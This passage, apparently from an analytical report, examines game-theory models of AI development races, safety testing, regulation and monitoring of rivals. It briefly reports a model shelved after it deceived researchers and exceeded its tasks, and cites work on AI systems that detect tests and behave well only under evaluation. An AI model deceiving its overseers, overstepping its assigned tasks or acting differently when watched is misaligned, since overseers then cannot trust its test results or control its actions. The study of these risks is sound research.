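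Maximising expected money can lead to almost certain ruin even when gambles repeat. Suppose each gamble has a 10% chance of killing a person and otherwise multiplies their wealth by ten. Each gamble multiplies expected wealth by nine, so someone who cares only about expected wealth never stops. They have a 12% chance of surviving 20 gambles. In the earlier example, a person with logarithmic utility would stop after seven gambles, with a 48% chance of survival. A person with a relative risk aversion of 2 would stop after one.

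The case for maximising expected utility applies even to a gamble faced only once. A standard theorem in decision theory shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function already reflects their fear of ruin. Maximising expected utility also avoids a problem with refusing every risk of extinction, which is that waiting may carry such a risk too.

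But the theorem doesn't determine which utility function to use. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption is 93% under one common assumption and 2.6% under another. No one has chosen between extinction and infinite consumption, so economists have to extrapolate from choices about ordinary incomes and small risks. Jones rejects logarithmic utility for such extreme cases because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

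An irreversible gamble removes the chance to learn more before deciding. An expected-utility calculation can account for this only if it includes waiting as an option. A calculation that compares launching now with never launching, like Bostrom's simplest one, may make launching now look better than it is.

### Why the first developer might keep its lead

A developer should count only the part of the prize that it expects to keep. Choi and colleagues describe several ways in which an early lead in AI could last:

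- People who use a system generate data that its developer can use to improve it, which attracts more users.
- A lab with a better system can use it to speed up its own research, including work on the next system.
- Customers find it costly to leave a system that has learned their habits or become part of their work.
- The cost of building leading systems is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

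Each advantage has limits. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that user data matters less if rivals can get similar data or if a system soon learns little from additional data. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), shared technical standards lower switching costs by making it easier to connect software to a different provider, but providers raise those costs when they store a customer's data and past interactions. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes many business customers as dependent on a single provider but notes that software for switching between models may weaken that dependence.

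### What the AI market looked like in 2025 and 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the market share of OpenAI, the early leader, fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The paper also found that the AI market became less concentrated. Its score on a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000.

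Yet the four largest firms still held 81% of the market, and the cost of training a leading system kept rising. The market therefore looks more like one that a few large firms share than one that a single winner takes.

Many customers also use several models at once. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found this was common among apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers. New models there gained users quickly, and their use levelled off within weeks. OpenRouter's users probably find switching easier than most businesses do, so these results may understate how well developers can keep their customers.

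Followers have stayed close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking skills in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't prepare their models for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 open models could do many of the programming and other computer tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth.

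Competitors that follow with cheaper models can shrink the prize without taking many customers, because their prices limit what the leaders can charge. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. Closed models continued to lead in valuable tasks, while open models did more of the cheap, high-volume work. Cheaper models are often less capable, so the comparison doesn't show how customers would respond if a developer cut the price of a single model.

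A lead could still become more decisive later. If AI made a lab's research five times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's speed. Followers might speed up too, but only if they had access to similar systems. Market shares also don't measure the military advantage a government might seek. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore much stronger against a winner-take-all market for current AI products than for superintelligence.

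### How exclusive the prize has to be

A race can continue even when the winner takes only a little more than the loser. Suppose in the two-lab example both labs release their systems, the first to finish gets a fixed share of the market, and the other gets the rest. In a disaster, a lab loses only its own share. The table shows what a lab gains by skipping safety testing when its rival tests.

| Share for the first to finish | Value of skipping | Value of testing | Gain from skipping |
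|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 46 | 26 |
| 80% | 61.2 | 46 | 15.2 |
| 60% | 50.4 | 46 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 45 | 46 | −1 |

Skipping safety testing has the higher expected value once the first lab to finish gets more than about 52% of the market, or about 57% if the prize is extremely large. Sharing the market more evenly weakens the incentive to race, as in Gan's model, but the split has to be close to even before the incentive disappears. This is partly because skipping gives a lab an 80% chance of finishing first. A shared market would be safer if the head start were smaller.

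The labs act on the shares they expect, so a false belief can be as dangerous as a true one. Suppose the market would in fact split equally, but both labs believe the winner will take everything. Each thinks skipping testing is worth 72 if its rival tests, so both skip. They discover that the prize was not exclusive only after they have taken the risk, and they receive 45 each when they could have had 46 by testing. Since both systems reach the market, the chance that at least one causes a disaster rises from about 4% to 19%, assuming their faults are independent.

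## What a test reveals, and what a rival's release reveals

A safety test is worth paying for only if the result could change what the developer does next. Economists call the expected gain from a better-informed decision the value of information. A lone developer that would release its system whatever the result gains nothing from a test. With a prize of 100 and a 10% risk of disaster, it expects 90 if it skips the test and 87 if it pays 3 for a result it ignores.

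### How accurate a test has to be

The test in the earlier examples catches 80% of dangerous faults, and the lab repairs every fault it catches. As noted earlier, a lone developer should skip a test that catches less than 30% of them. If the test caught only 20%, testing would be worth 0.92 × 100 − 3 = 89, against 90 for skipping.

Repairs matter as much as detection. If the test catches 80% of faults, the lab must be able to repair more than 37.5% of those before the test is worth its cost. If it can't repair any in time, it can only shelve the faulty system, which saves it nothing unless a disaster would bring losses beyond the prize. If the lab would also have to pay 50 in damages, shelving the systems that fail the test saves 0.08 × 50 = 4 on average, just enough to cover the test.

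False alarms can remove even that small gain. Suppose the test also flags 5% of safe systems. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so a flagged system has a 64% chance of being faulty. If the lab releases a flagged system anyway, it expects to gain 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 50 = 4, whereas shelving it yields nothing. The lab therefore releases every system, and the money spent on testing is wasted. If damages were 200 instead of 50, the lab would shelve flagged systems, and testing would leave it 8.5 better off.

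Test results sometimes stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it was giving up an improvement to a product it already sold, a much smaller loss than the whole prize.

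### What a clean result proves

A clean result is reassuring only if a faulty system would probably have failed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which the odds that an AI system is malicious start out even, and a malicious system would misbehave at random in 1% of tasks. After about 1,000 tasks without misbehaviour, the odds that the system is malicious are below 1 in 20,000.

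The paper calls this reasoning naive, because a system that can tell a test from real use might misbehave only in real use. If a malicious system recognised 90% of the 1,000 tests and behaved well in them, only about 100 would provide any evidence, and the chance that the system was malicious would still be 27%. If it recognised every test, the chance would stay at 50%, however many tests the lab ran.

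Graders sometimes miss failures or mark successes as failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers these errors and looks for a statistical guarantee on the probability that a system will fail in a way that testing has not uncovered. A lab needs a figure like this to calculate what a test is worth, because it can't otherwise know how much risk remains when a test finds no failures.

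### Why better tests don't end the race

In the two-lab example, a more accurate test barely changes the temptation to skip testing. The last column of the table shows how much a disaster would have to harm each lab for testing to be the best reply to a rival that tests.

| Faults caught | Both labs test | One skips, rival tests: value to the skipper | Gain from skipping | Shared harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
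| 20% | 43 | 72 | 29 | 1,813 |
| 80% | 46 | 72 | 26 | 406 |
| 100% | 47 | 72 | 25 | 313 |

Even if the test were perfect, a lab would be 25 better off skipping it, because a lab that tests still loses the head start. If the perfect test were also free, skipping would be worth 72 and testing only 50. A faster test would reduce the incentive to skip by more, because it would shrink the head start.

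If a test catches less than 60% of faults, two racing labs are both better off when they both skip it, getting 45 each, than when they both use it. For a lone developer, the threshold is only 30%. It is twice as high for the racing labs because each pays for the test every time but wins only half the time. Better tests help much more when the labs share the harm. Raising the catch rate from 20% to 80% then reduces the harm needed to deter skipping by more than three-quarters.

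### Releasing a system as a way to test it

A lab can also find out whether its system is safe by releasing it. In Choi and colleagues' two-period model, a firm chooses between releasing its system in the first period and testing it. If it releases the system, it learns for certain whether the system is safe and can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period, but it is liable for any disaster. A firm that tests instead gives up the first period's sales and catches only some unsafe systems.

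Suppose that a safe system earns 100 in each period, the liability is 1,000 and both periods count equally. If *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe and *d* is the share of unsafe systems that the test catches, a lone firm expects:

- Releasing now: 200 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*
- Testing first: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* × (1 − *d*)

With a test that catches 80%, the firm releases at once if the risk is below 11.1%, tests first if it is between 11.1% and 33.3%, and never releases if it is higher. With a single period, it would release only if the risk were below 9.1%. Between 9.1% and 11.1%, it releases even though it expects to lose money in the first period, because releasing lets it learn whether to continue in the second.

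If the test catches fewer than half of unsafe systems, the firm never uses it. Instead, the firm releases the system immediately if the risk is below 16.7% and abandons it otherwise. An inaccurate test can therefore lead a firm to try out a risky system on the public, even without a rival.

### Two firms whose systems may share a fault

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market equally. If one releases first and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other follows. The two systems may have the same faults, because AI developers use similar methods and many products rely on the same few underlying models. Each firm sees whether its rival's released system was safe, but not its rival's test results.

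The model is easiest to follow when the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe and the tests are perfect. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market and the other numbers stay the same, the payoffs to each firm are:

| Risk that the systems are unsafe | Both wait and test | Both release now | Release while the rival waits | Wait while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 40 | 62 | 18 |
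| 12% | 44 | 28 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 15% | 42.5 | 10 | 3 | 17 |

At a risk of 10%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that releases alone loses 10 on average in the first period (0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,000). But if the system is safe, the firm gets 80% of the second-period market instead of 50%, which is worth 0.90 × 30 = 27 on average. Each firm therefore releases regardless of what the other does, and each ends up with 40 when it could have had 45.

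At 12%, the firms rush only if they expect each other to. A firm that releases alone now loses 32 in the first period and gains 26.4 in the second, so it would rather wait if its rival waits. If its rival releases and it does too, they split the market and each bears only half of the first-period loss. The firm then loses 16 and still gains 26.4, so it would rather release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off if both waited.

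At a risk of 15%, the first-period loss is so large that both firms wait. The boundaries between the three outcomes are at risks of about 11.5% and 13.8%, but they depend on the share of the market that the first mover keeps. At a risk of 10%, each firm releases regardless of what its rival does if that share is above about 61%, and a FOMO-driven race is possible if it is above about 56%.

Shared faults make these races more likely. If the two systems' faults were independent, the chance that both were safe would be 81% instead of 90%. The first mover would then be less likely to face a competitor in the second period, so its advantage would be worth 24.3 instead of 27.

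When the risk is 10%, better tests don't stop the firms from rushing. If the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, waiting is worth 27 to each firm, so both prefer to release immediately, which is worth 40. A perfect test raises the value of waiting to 45, so both would rather agree to wait, but they still release immediately.

### Waiting for the rival to go first

A rival's release can also give a firm a reason to wait. Suppose a firm's system has a 10% chance of being unsafe and then passes a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems. The risk falls to about 2%. If the firm then sees its rival's system cause a disaster, and the correlation between their faults is 0.5 (where 0 means independent and 1 means identical), the risk rises to about 20%. With a liability of 1,000, the firm would no longer release. At a correlation of 0.1, the risk would be only 4.5%, and the firm would still rely on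 its own test and release.

When faults are identical, the firm that waits learns everything from the firm that releases, without taking the risk itself. This can leave both firms waiting when they would rather both release. If the test in the table's 15% case caught 70% of unsafe systems instead of all of them, each firm would get only 4.25 if both waited, but 10 if both released at once. A firm that released alone would get 3, and its waiting rival would get 17. Each firm therefore waits, hoping that the other will release first.

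Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, compared with the level that would maximize the two firms' combined earnings. The public may prefer it, because waiting lowers the chance of a disaster in the example from 15% to about 7.7%. They show that if a disaster would do enough social harm and the two periods count equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early.

As the risk rises, the distortion in the model changes from premature release to insufficient entry, then disappears once the firms would wait whether they competed or cooperated. The risks at which these changes occur are high because Choi and colleagues calculate them for a liability equal to one period's profit. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, premature release can occur at risks between 50% and about 62%, and insufficient entry between 62% and 73%. Each problem arises only at some combinations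 of test accuracy and correlation. These ranges also assume that firms coordinate on waiting when both waiting and rushing are equilibria, so FOMO-driven races can occur at risks above 62%.

### When a release can't be undone

In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does any more harm. This assumption is reasonable for many faults in a system that runs on the developer's own servers. But a developer can't recall a system that thousands of people have downloaded, or bring back people killed in a disaster.

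A firm that can't withdraw its system can't use what it learns from releasing it. In one example, the lone firm faces a 10% risk and has a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems. If it can withdraw the system, releasing now is worth 80 and testing first is worth 70, so it releases. If it can't, it has an expected loss of 10 in each period, so releasing now is worth −20 and the firm tests first.

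At a risk of 10%, the same change would stop the two firms from rushing. If the harm continued and they had to pay for it again in the second period, releasing together would be worth −10 to each, and each firm would prefer to wait whatever its rival did. But if paying the first 1,000 bankrupted them, they could not pay again. Their payoffs would then be the same as before, and they would still rush, although the public would suffer twice the harm.

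Withdrawal also explains one of the paper's stranger results, that a larger harm to society can make early release better for society if the second period counts twice as much as the first and tests catch half of unsafe systems. An early disaster ends when the firm withdraws its system, but a disaster in the second period happens when harm counts for more. This argument fails if the catastrophe is irreversible.

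### When delay is worth its cost

Developers sometimes defend early release as the best way to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the only way to deal with AI's risks was "to ship product and learn". *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) examines when releasing early to learn would be right for society as a whole.

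In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely people adopt a technology in each of two periods. Suppose that in each period, full adoption brings benefits of 100 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 400. If the planner can't learn whether the technology is harmful, it should adopt it only if the risk of harm is below 25%. If full adoption in the first period reveals the harm and the planner can then reverse the adoption, the limit rises to 40%. At a risk of 30%, society loses 20 on average in the first period but gains 70 in the second, because it keeps the technology only if it is safe.

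The case for early adoption weakens if researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory. Immediate adoption is worth 50, and waiting for the laboratory results is worth more if they would reveal the harm more than 78% of the time. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption at a 30% risk would lose 40, so a much lower detection rate would justify a delay. Gans finds that even without a laboratory, irreversibility makes an optimistic planner slow down, while a pessimistic one may allow limited adoption to learn about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risks simply as time passes, and conclude that adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

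The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans points out that a laboratory can't show how people will change their behaviour once a technology is widespread. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first but later give them new ways to learn. But a lab can find out whether a system helps people make a biological weapon before selling the system to anyone. The case for learning through release is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry people most.

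### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

A regulator might leave these decisions to the developer and make it pay for any harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this can fail when the two disagree about the risk. Suppose a system would earn the developer 100, and the regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of doing 2,000 worth of harm to the public. The expected harm is 200, so the regulator would block the release. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only 20, so it releases the system.

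The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. A charge of 200 would stop this release. But setting a tax that leads the developer to run a trial of the right size is harder. A trial with more users reveals more about the risks but also exposes the public to more harm. An optimistic developer expects good results and wants too large a trial. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

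Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial, and limits the number of users in the trial. After seeing the results, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In the model, every developer wants to sell at least as many licences as the limit allows, so the regulator gets a trial of the right size without knowing what the developer believes.

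Companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a firm would do so to learn about risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. The researchers regard it as a trial to learn about such risks.

The rule's advantage depends on the regulator's judgement. The model measures social welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so blocking a safe and useful system would count as a success if the regulator wrongly thought it dangerous. The model also has only one developer, who never has to guess what a rival will do.

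## What developers believe about their rivals

A lab in a race has to guess how dangerous its rival's system would be and whether the rival would hold back if the lab did. It can rarely check either guess. If it guesses wrong, it may race against a rival that was willing to stop, or rush to protect the world from a system no more dangerous than its own.

### The incentive from thinking oneself safer

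In Tan's model of two developers close to deploying artificial general intelligence, the shared harm from a disaster cancels out because the two systems are equally dangerous. It no longer cancels if a developer thinks its own system is safer. Let *a* be the probability that the developer's own system works safely and *b* the probability that its rival's does, both as the developer sees them. *W* is again the prize, *D* the harm to each developer and *I* the cost of deploying. The developer compares:

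- Deploying first: *aW* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − *b*)*D*

Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of deploying gives

*aW* − *I* + (*a* − *b*)*D*.

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the shared harm multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the deployment cost is 9, as before, and the harm is 1,000. If the developer believes that its own system has a 10% risk of disaster and its rival's has 20%, the premium is (0.20 − 0.10) × 1,000 = 100. Deploying first is still worth −19, but waiting is now worth −200 instead of the −100 it would be worth if the risks were equal, so the advantage of deploying rises from 81 to 181. The developer would rush to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing to it. The premium grows with the harm, so developers who fear a worse disaster have more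 reason to hurry.

Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies. In Tan's account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a company at the frontier has more influence over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as misaligned systems at OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman of OpenAI presents American AI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

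The argument for deploying first can be sound. If a careless rival is certain to deploy, and a more careful lab can prevent that by deploying first, the careful lab cuts everyone's risk from 20% to 10%. But the lab should wait if the rival has less than a 9.5% chance of deploying, because deploying gives the lab an expected loss of 19 whatever the rival would have done. Deploying first also has to stop the rival, because if the rival releases its system anyway, the world has two dangerous systems, and the chance of at least one disaster is 28% if their faults are independent. And if the lab gives up its safety advantage to deploy first, doing so no longer reduces the risk.

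The argument fails when every lab believes it. Suppose two labs' systems each have a 15% risk, but each lab puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%. Each expects to make the world safer by winning, but the risk is 15% whoever wins. The labs may then give up safety for an improvement that doesn't exist.

In the two-lab example, with a shared harm of 500, each lab tests if it expects the other to test. Suppose each lab doubts the quality of its rival's tests and thinks the rival's system would still have a 12% risk after testing, not 2%. Skipping its own test then seems to raise the total risk by only 3.4 percentage points (from 7% to 10.4%) instead of 6.4. The harm needed to deter it from skipping rises from about 406 to 765, which is more than 500, so both labs skip testing and the true risk rises from 2% to 10%.

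If a lab put the risk of disaster from its rival's system above about 23%, skipping its own test would seem to make everyone safer, because it would keep the rival's system off the market more often. The more the lab worried about disaster, the more eager it would then be to skip the test.

### The unilateralist's curse

Tan links the saviour premium to the "unilateralist's curse", but the curse can occur even when nobody overrates themselves. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who can each do something that would affect everyone, such as publishing details of a dangerous virus. All of them want only the common good, and each judges independently whether the act would do more good than harm. Their errors are random, as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. A harmful act will still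 happen if just one of them is optimistic enough about it to go ahead.

Suppose that each of *N* labs has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous release safe. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If five labs each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten labs, it is 65%. The most optimistic lab decides for all of them, even though their average judgement would be a good guide. If the five labs voted and followed the majority, they would release the dangerous system less than 1% of the time.

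Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a mistaken belief about a rival. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a similar remark by Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

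A lab can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Suppose that a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each of five labs judges correctly 90% of the time. A lab that judges the release safe would normally be 90% sure. But its decision matters only if the other four have all judged the release dangerous, and in that case the chance of the release being safe is about 1 in 730. The lab should therefore hold back unless its evidence is much stronger than usual. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that labs share their evidence, or defer to a vote or an existing rule even when they disagree with it.

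The curse can also prevent restraint. If a pause needs all five labs to take part, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

These figures apply only if labs make mistakes independently. Labs that use similar tests and read the same research may all miss the same fault. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10% however many labs there were, but a vote wouldn't reduce it. Labs in a race also want the prize, so each may release a system that it wouldn't have released if it cared only about the common good.

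An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting without wider consent has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier scholars may have deferred to authority so much that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. AI labs hardly need that correction, because they already stand to win the prize by moving first.

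### When a lab can see its rival stop

Whether a lab tests often depends on whether it expects its rival to test. In the two-lab example with a shared harm of 500, a lab should test only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will. If the harm is 1,000, it needs to be only 25% sure.

A lab that can observe its rival has to guess less about it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop a technology at the same time until each stops for good. They study the effects of transparency (how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped) and trust (how likely a firm thinks its rival is to respond rationally and stop).

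Each firm weighs the growth of its profits against the risk of losing them. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues, but it stops if the risk is 4%. Firms with large and small profits follow the same rule because it depends on the percentage growth in profits, not their size.

The growth rate of a firm's profits depends partly on its rival. In the earlier example, where two level firms raise their profits at a rate of 0.8, only 0.3 comes from better technology being worth more, and the other 0.5 comes from taking customers from the rival. That race lasts at most about 3.5 units of time, because a firm that stops then can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

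The lower bound comes from a firm whose rival never started. That firm soon has nearly all the customers and little to gain from winning the rest, so it stops after about 1.9 units. In a race, the last firm still developing faces a rival at least as advanced as one that never started, so it has at least as much to gain from continuing. Competition can therefore lead firms to develop the technology beyond 1.9 units, up to 3.5, where the rate of disaster is almost twice as high.

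These bounds hold only if the danger ends when development does. If the technology remained dangerous after the firms had built it, stopping would spare them only the additional danger from further development, so a high but constant danger would never lead them to stop racing.

### What slow detection does

News of a stop may take time to reach the other firm. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology is already so dangerous that both firms would gladly stop together. If the unit of time is a year, disasters occur at a rate of 1 a year while either firm is developing, which means a 63% chance within the first year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 10% a year. As multiples of its current annual profit, a firm's prospects are worth:

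- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does

A firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium in this example only if the rival would take more than 15 years, on average, to notice. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a firm will stop first even if its rival has only a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster.

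With shorter detection delays, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second and gain a lead in the meantime. Both may therefore hold out for a while, as in a game of chicken. When detection is fast, a firm gains little by holding out, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### When a rival may never stop

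So far each firm has been certain that its rival would stop on seeing it stop. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. A real firm might behave like this because it doesn't believe in the danger. Trust is now the probability that the rival is an ordinary firm, which weighs profit against danger. If a stop takes two years to detect on average, the example has three zones of trust:

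- **Below about 9%**, no firm ever stops, and a disaster is certain.
- **Between 9% and 17%**, ordinary firms may all stop at once or all race until disaster, depending on what each expects. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **Above 17%**, a firm will stop first if it expects its rival to keep racing until it notices. Two ordinary firms may still race forever while each waits for the other, but this becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50% trust, the chance is at most 4.4%.

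These thresholds are low because racing in the example is so dangerous that firms have little to lose by stopping. If disasters occurred at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, ordinary firms would stop only if trust reached about 38%.

A firm may find it worthwhile to stop even when its trust in its rival is far too low to make anyone safe. At 10% trust, an ordinary firm may choose to stop, but there is still a 90% chance that its rival will race on until disaster.

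### Why more transparency can at first make things worse

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because an ordinary rival will follow sooner. It also makes racing until the rival has visibly stopped more attractive. The table shows a firm's expected value at 10% trust, again as a multiple of its current annual profit.

| Average time to detect a stop | Both ordinary firms stop now | Rival stops now if ordinary, firm waits for proof | Firm stops first, rival races until it notices | Both race until disaster |
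|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 1 month | 1.67 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 1.18 |

With a two-year delay, two ordinary firms will both stop today if each expects the other to stop. Waiting for proof would mean developing a very dangerous technology for another two years on average, and is worth slightly less than stopping.

If better monitoring cuts the delay to a year, each firm does better by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so a plan to stop on the same day fails. Neither firm will stop first, because stopping first is worth 1.13 and racing is worth 1.18. Both race until disaster, although they could have stopped if monitoring had been worse.

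When the delay is only a month, stopping first is worth more than racing, so racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium. Two ordinary firms that each hope the other will stop first may still fail to stop up to 25% of the time. The harmful range in this example runs from an average delay of about 18 months down to about 10 months. Even with instant detection, the firms would still race until disaster if trust were below about 5%.

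### How quickly a lab must notice a secret advance

Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, real developers can start again after they stop, so a lab that pauses must also watch for a rival that only pretends to pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh explain that hidden progress makes a slow pace harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

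*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a country would have to respond. In its scenario, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. At first, about four-fifths of the country's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

The leader can deter cheating without being certain of catching it. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating by advancing in secret is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival discovers it in time and resumes the race. If the chance of discovery is 32%, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, so the country gains nothing over restraint.

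But computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a cheat that needed 12 months to catch up at the start would need only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret advance would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. After two years, they would need to detect cheating at about twice the original rate to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32%.

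Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and a 32% chance of detection deters only a country that weighs them this way. Monitoring at that level offers little protection against a rival that would cheat regardless, because a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time.

### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing its restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's model deals with different information from the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams tend to be safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, so the two results only appear to conflict. In the older model, a team may learn how strong its rival is, and then both choose their safety levels once, at the same time. The team then knows how much it could gain by cutting corners, but neither team can respond to the other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns whether its rival has stopped, and can stop in return.

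Even information about strength is dangerous mainly in highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure decisiveness with a number, *m*. If two equally strong states have the same safety level and one lowers its level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 73% when *m* is 10. In their main example, public knowledge becomes the riskier kind when *m* exceeds about 6.

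They illustrate the effects of information with several Cold War cases. In October 1957, the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it had a close rival in space. The United States revived a delayed satellite project and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, completed its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without starting a regional race. This fits the model, but the secrecy may not have mattered much if few of South Africa's neighbours could have joined a race.

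False information about a large gap can also lead to a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented this race. But the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of a Soviet lead can't be the whole explanation.

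A lab often learns about its rival's strength and restraint from the same evidence. An inspector who confirms that a lab has paused a training run may also find out how close the lab was to finishing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is the sum of its past efforts, so a firm that reveals a steady capability also shows that it has paused. This information helps if the rival still has time to respond. If both labs are about to decide for the last time whether to test or skip, and they learn that the race is close, each mainly learns how much it could gain by skipping.

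## Whether people and firms behave as the models predict

The developers in these models choose the option with the highest expected value, but real people misjudge odds, copy each other and care about things other than money. Two researchers have therefore put volunteers into a small version of the race, and two others have looked for signs of haste in a scientific field where they can measure the quality of the work. AI labs are harder to study because nobody sees what a lab would have done without rivals.

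### An AI race with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of Han's earlier model, in which two developers race over many rounds. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe (equivalent to testing) or Unsafe (equivalent to skipping it) before seeing the other's choice.

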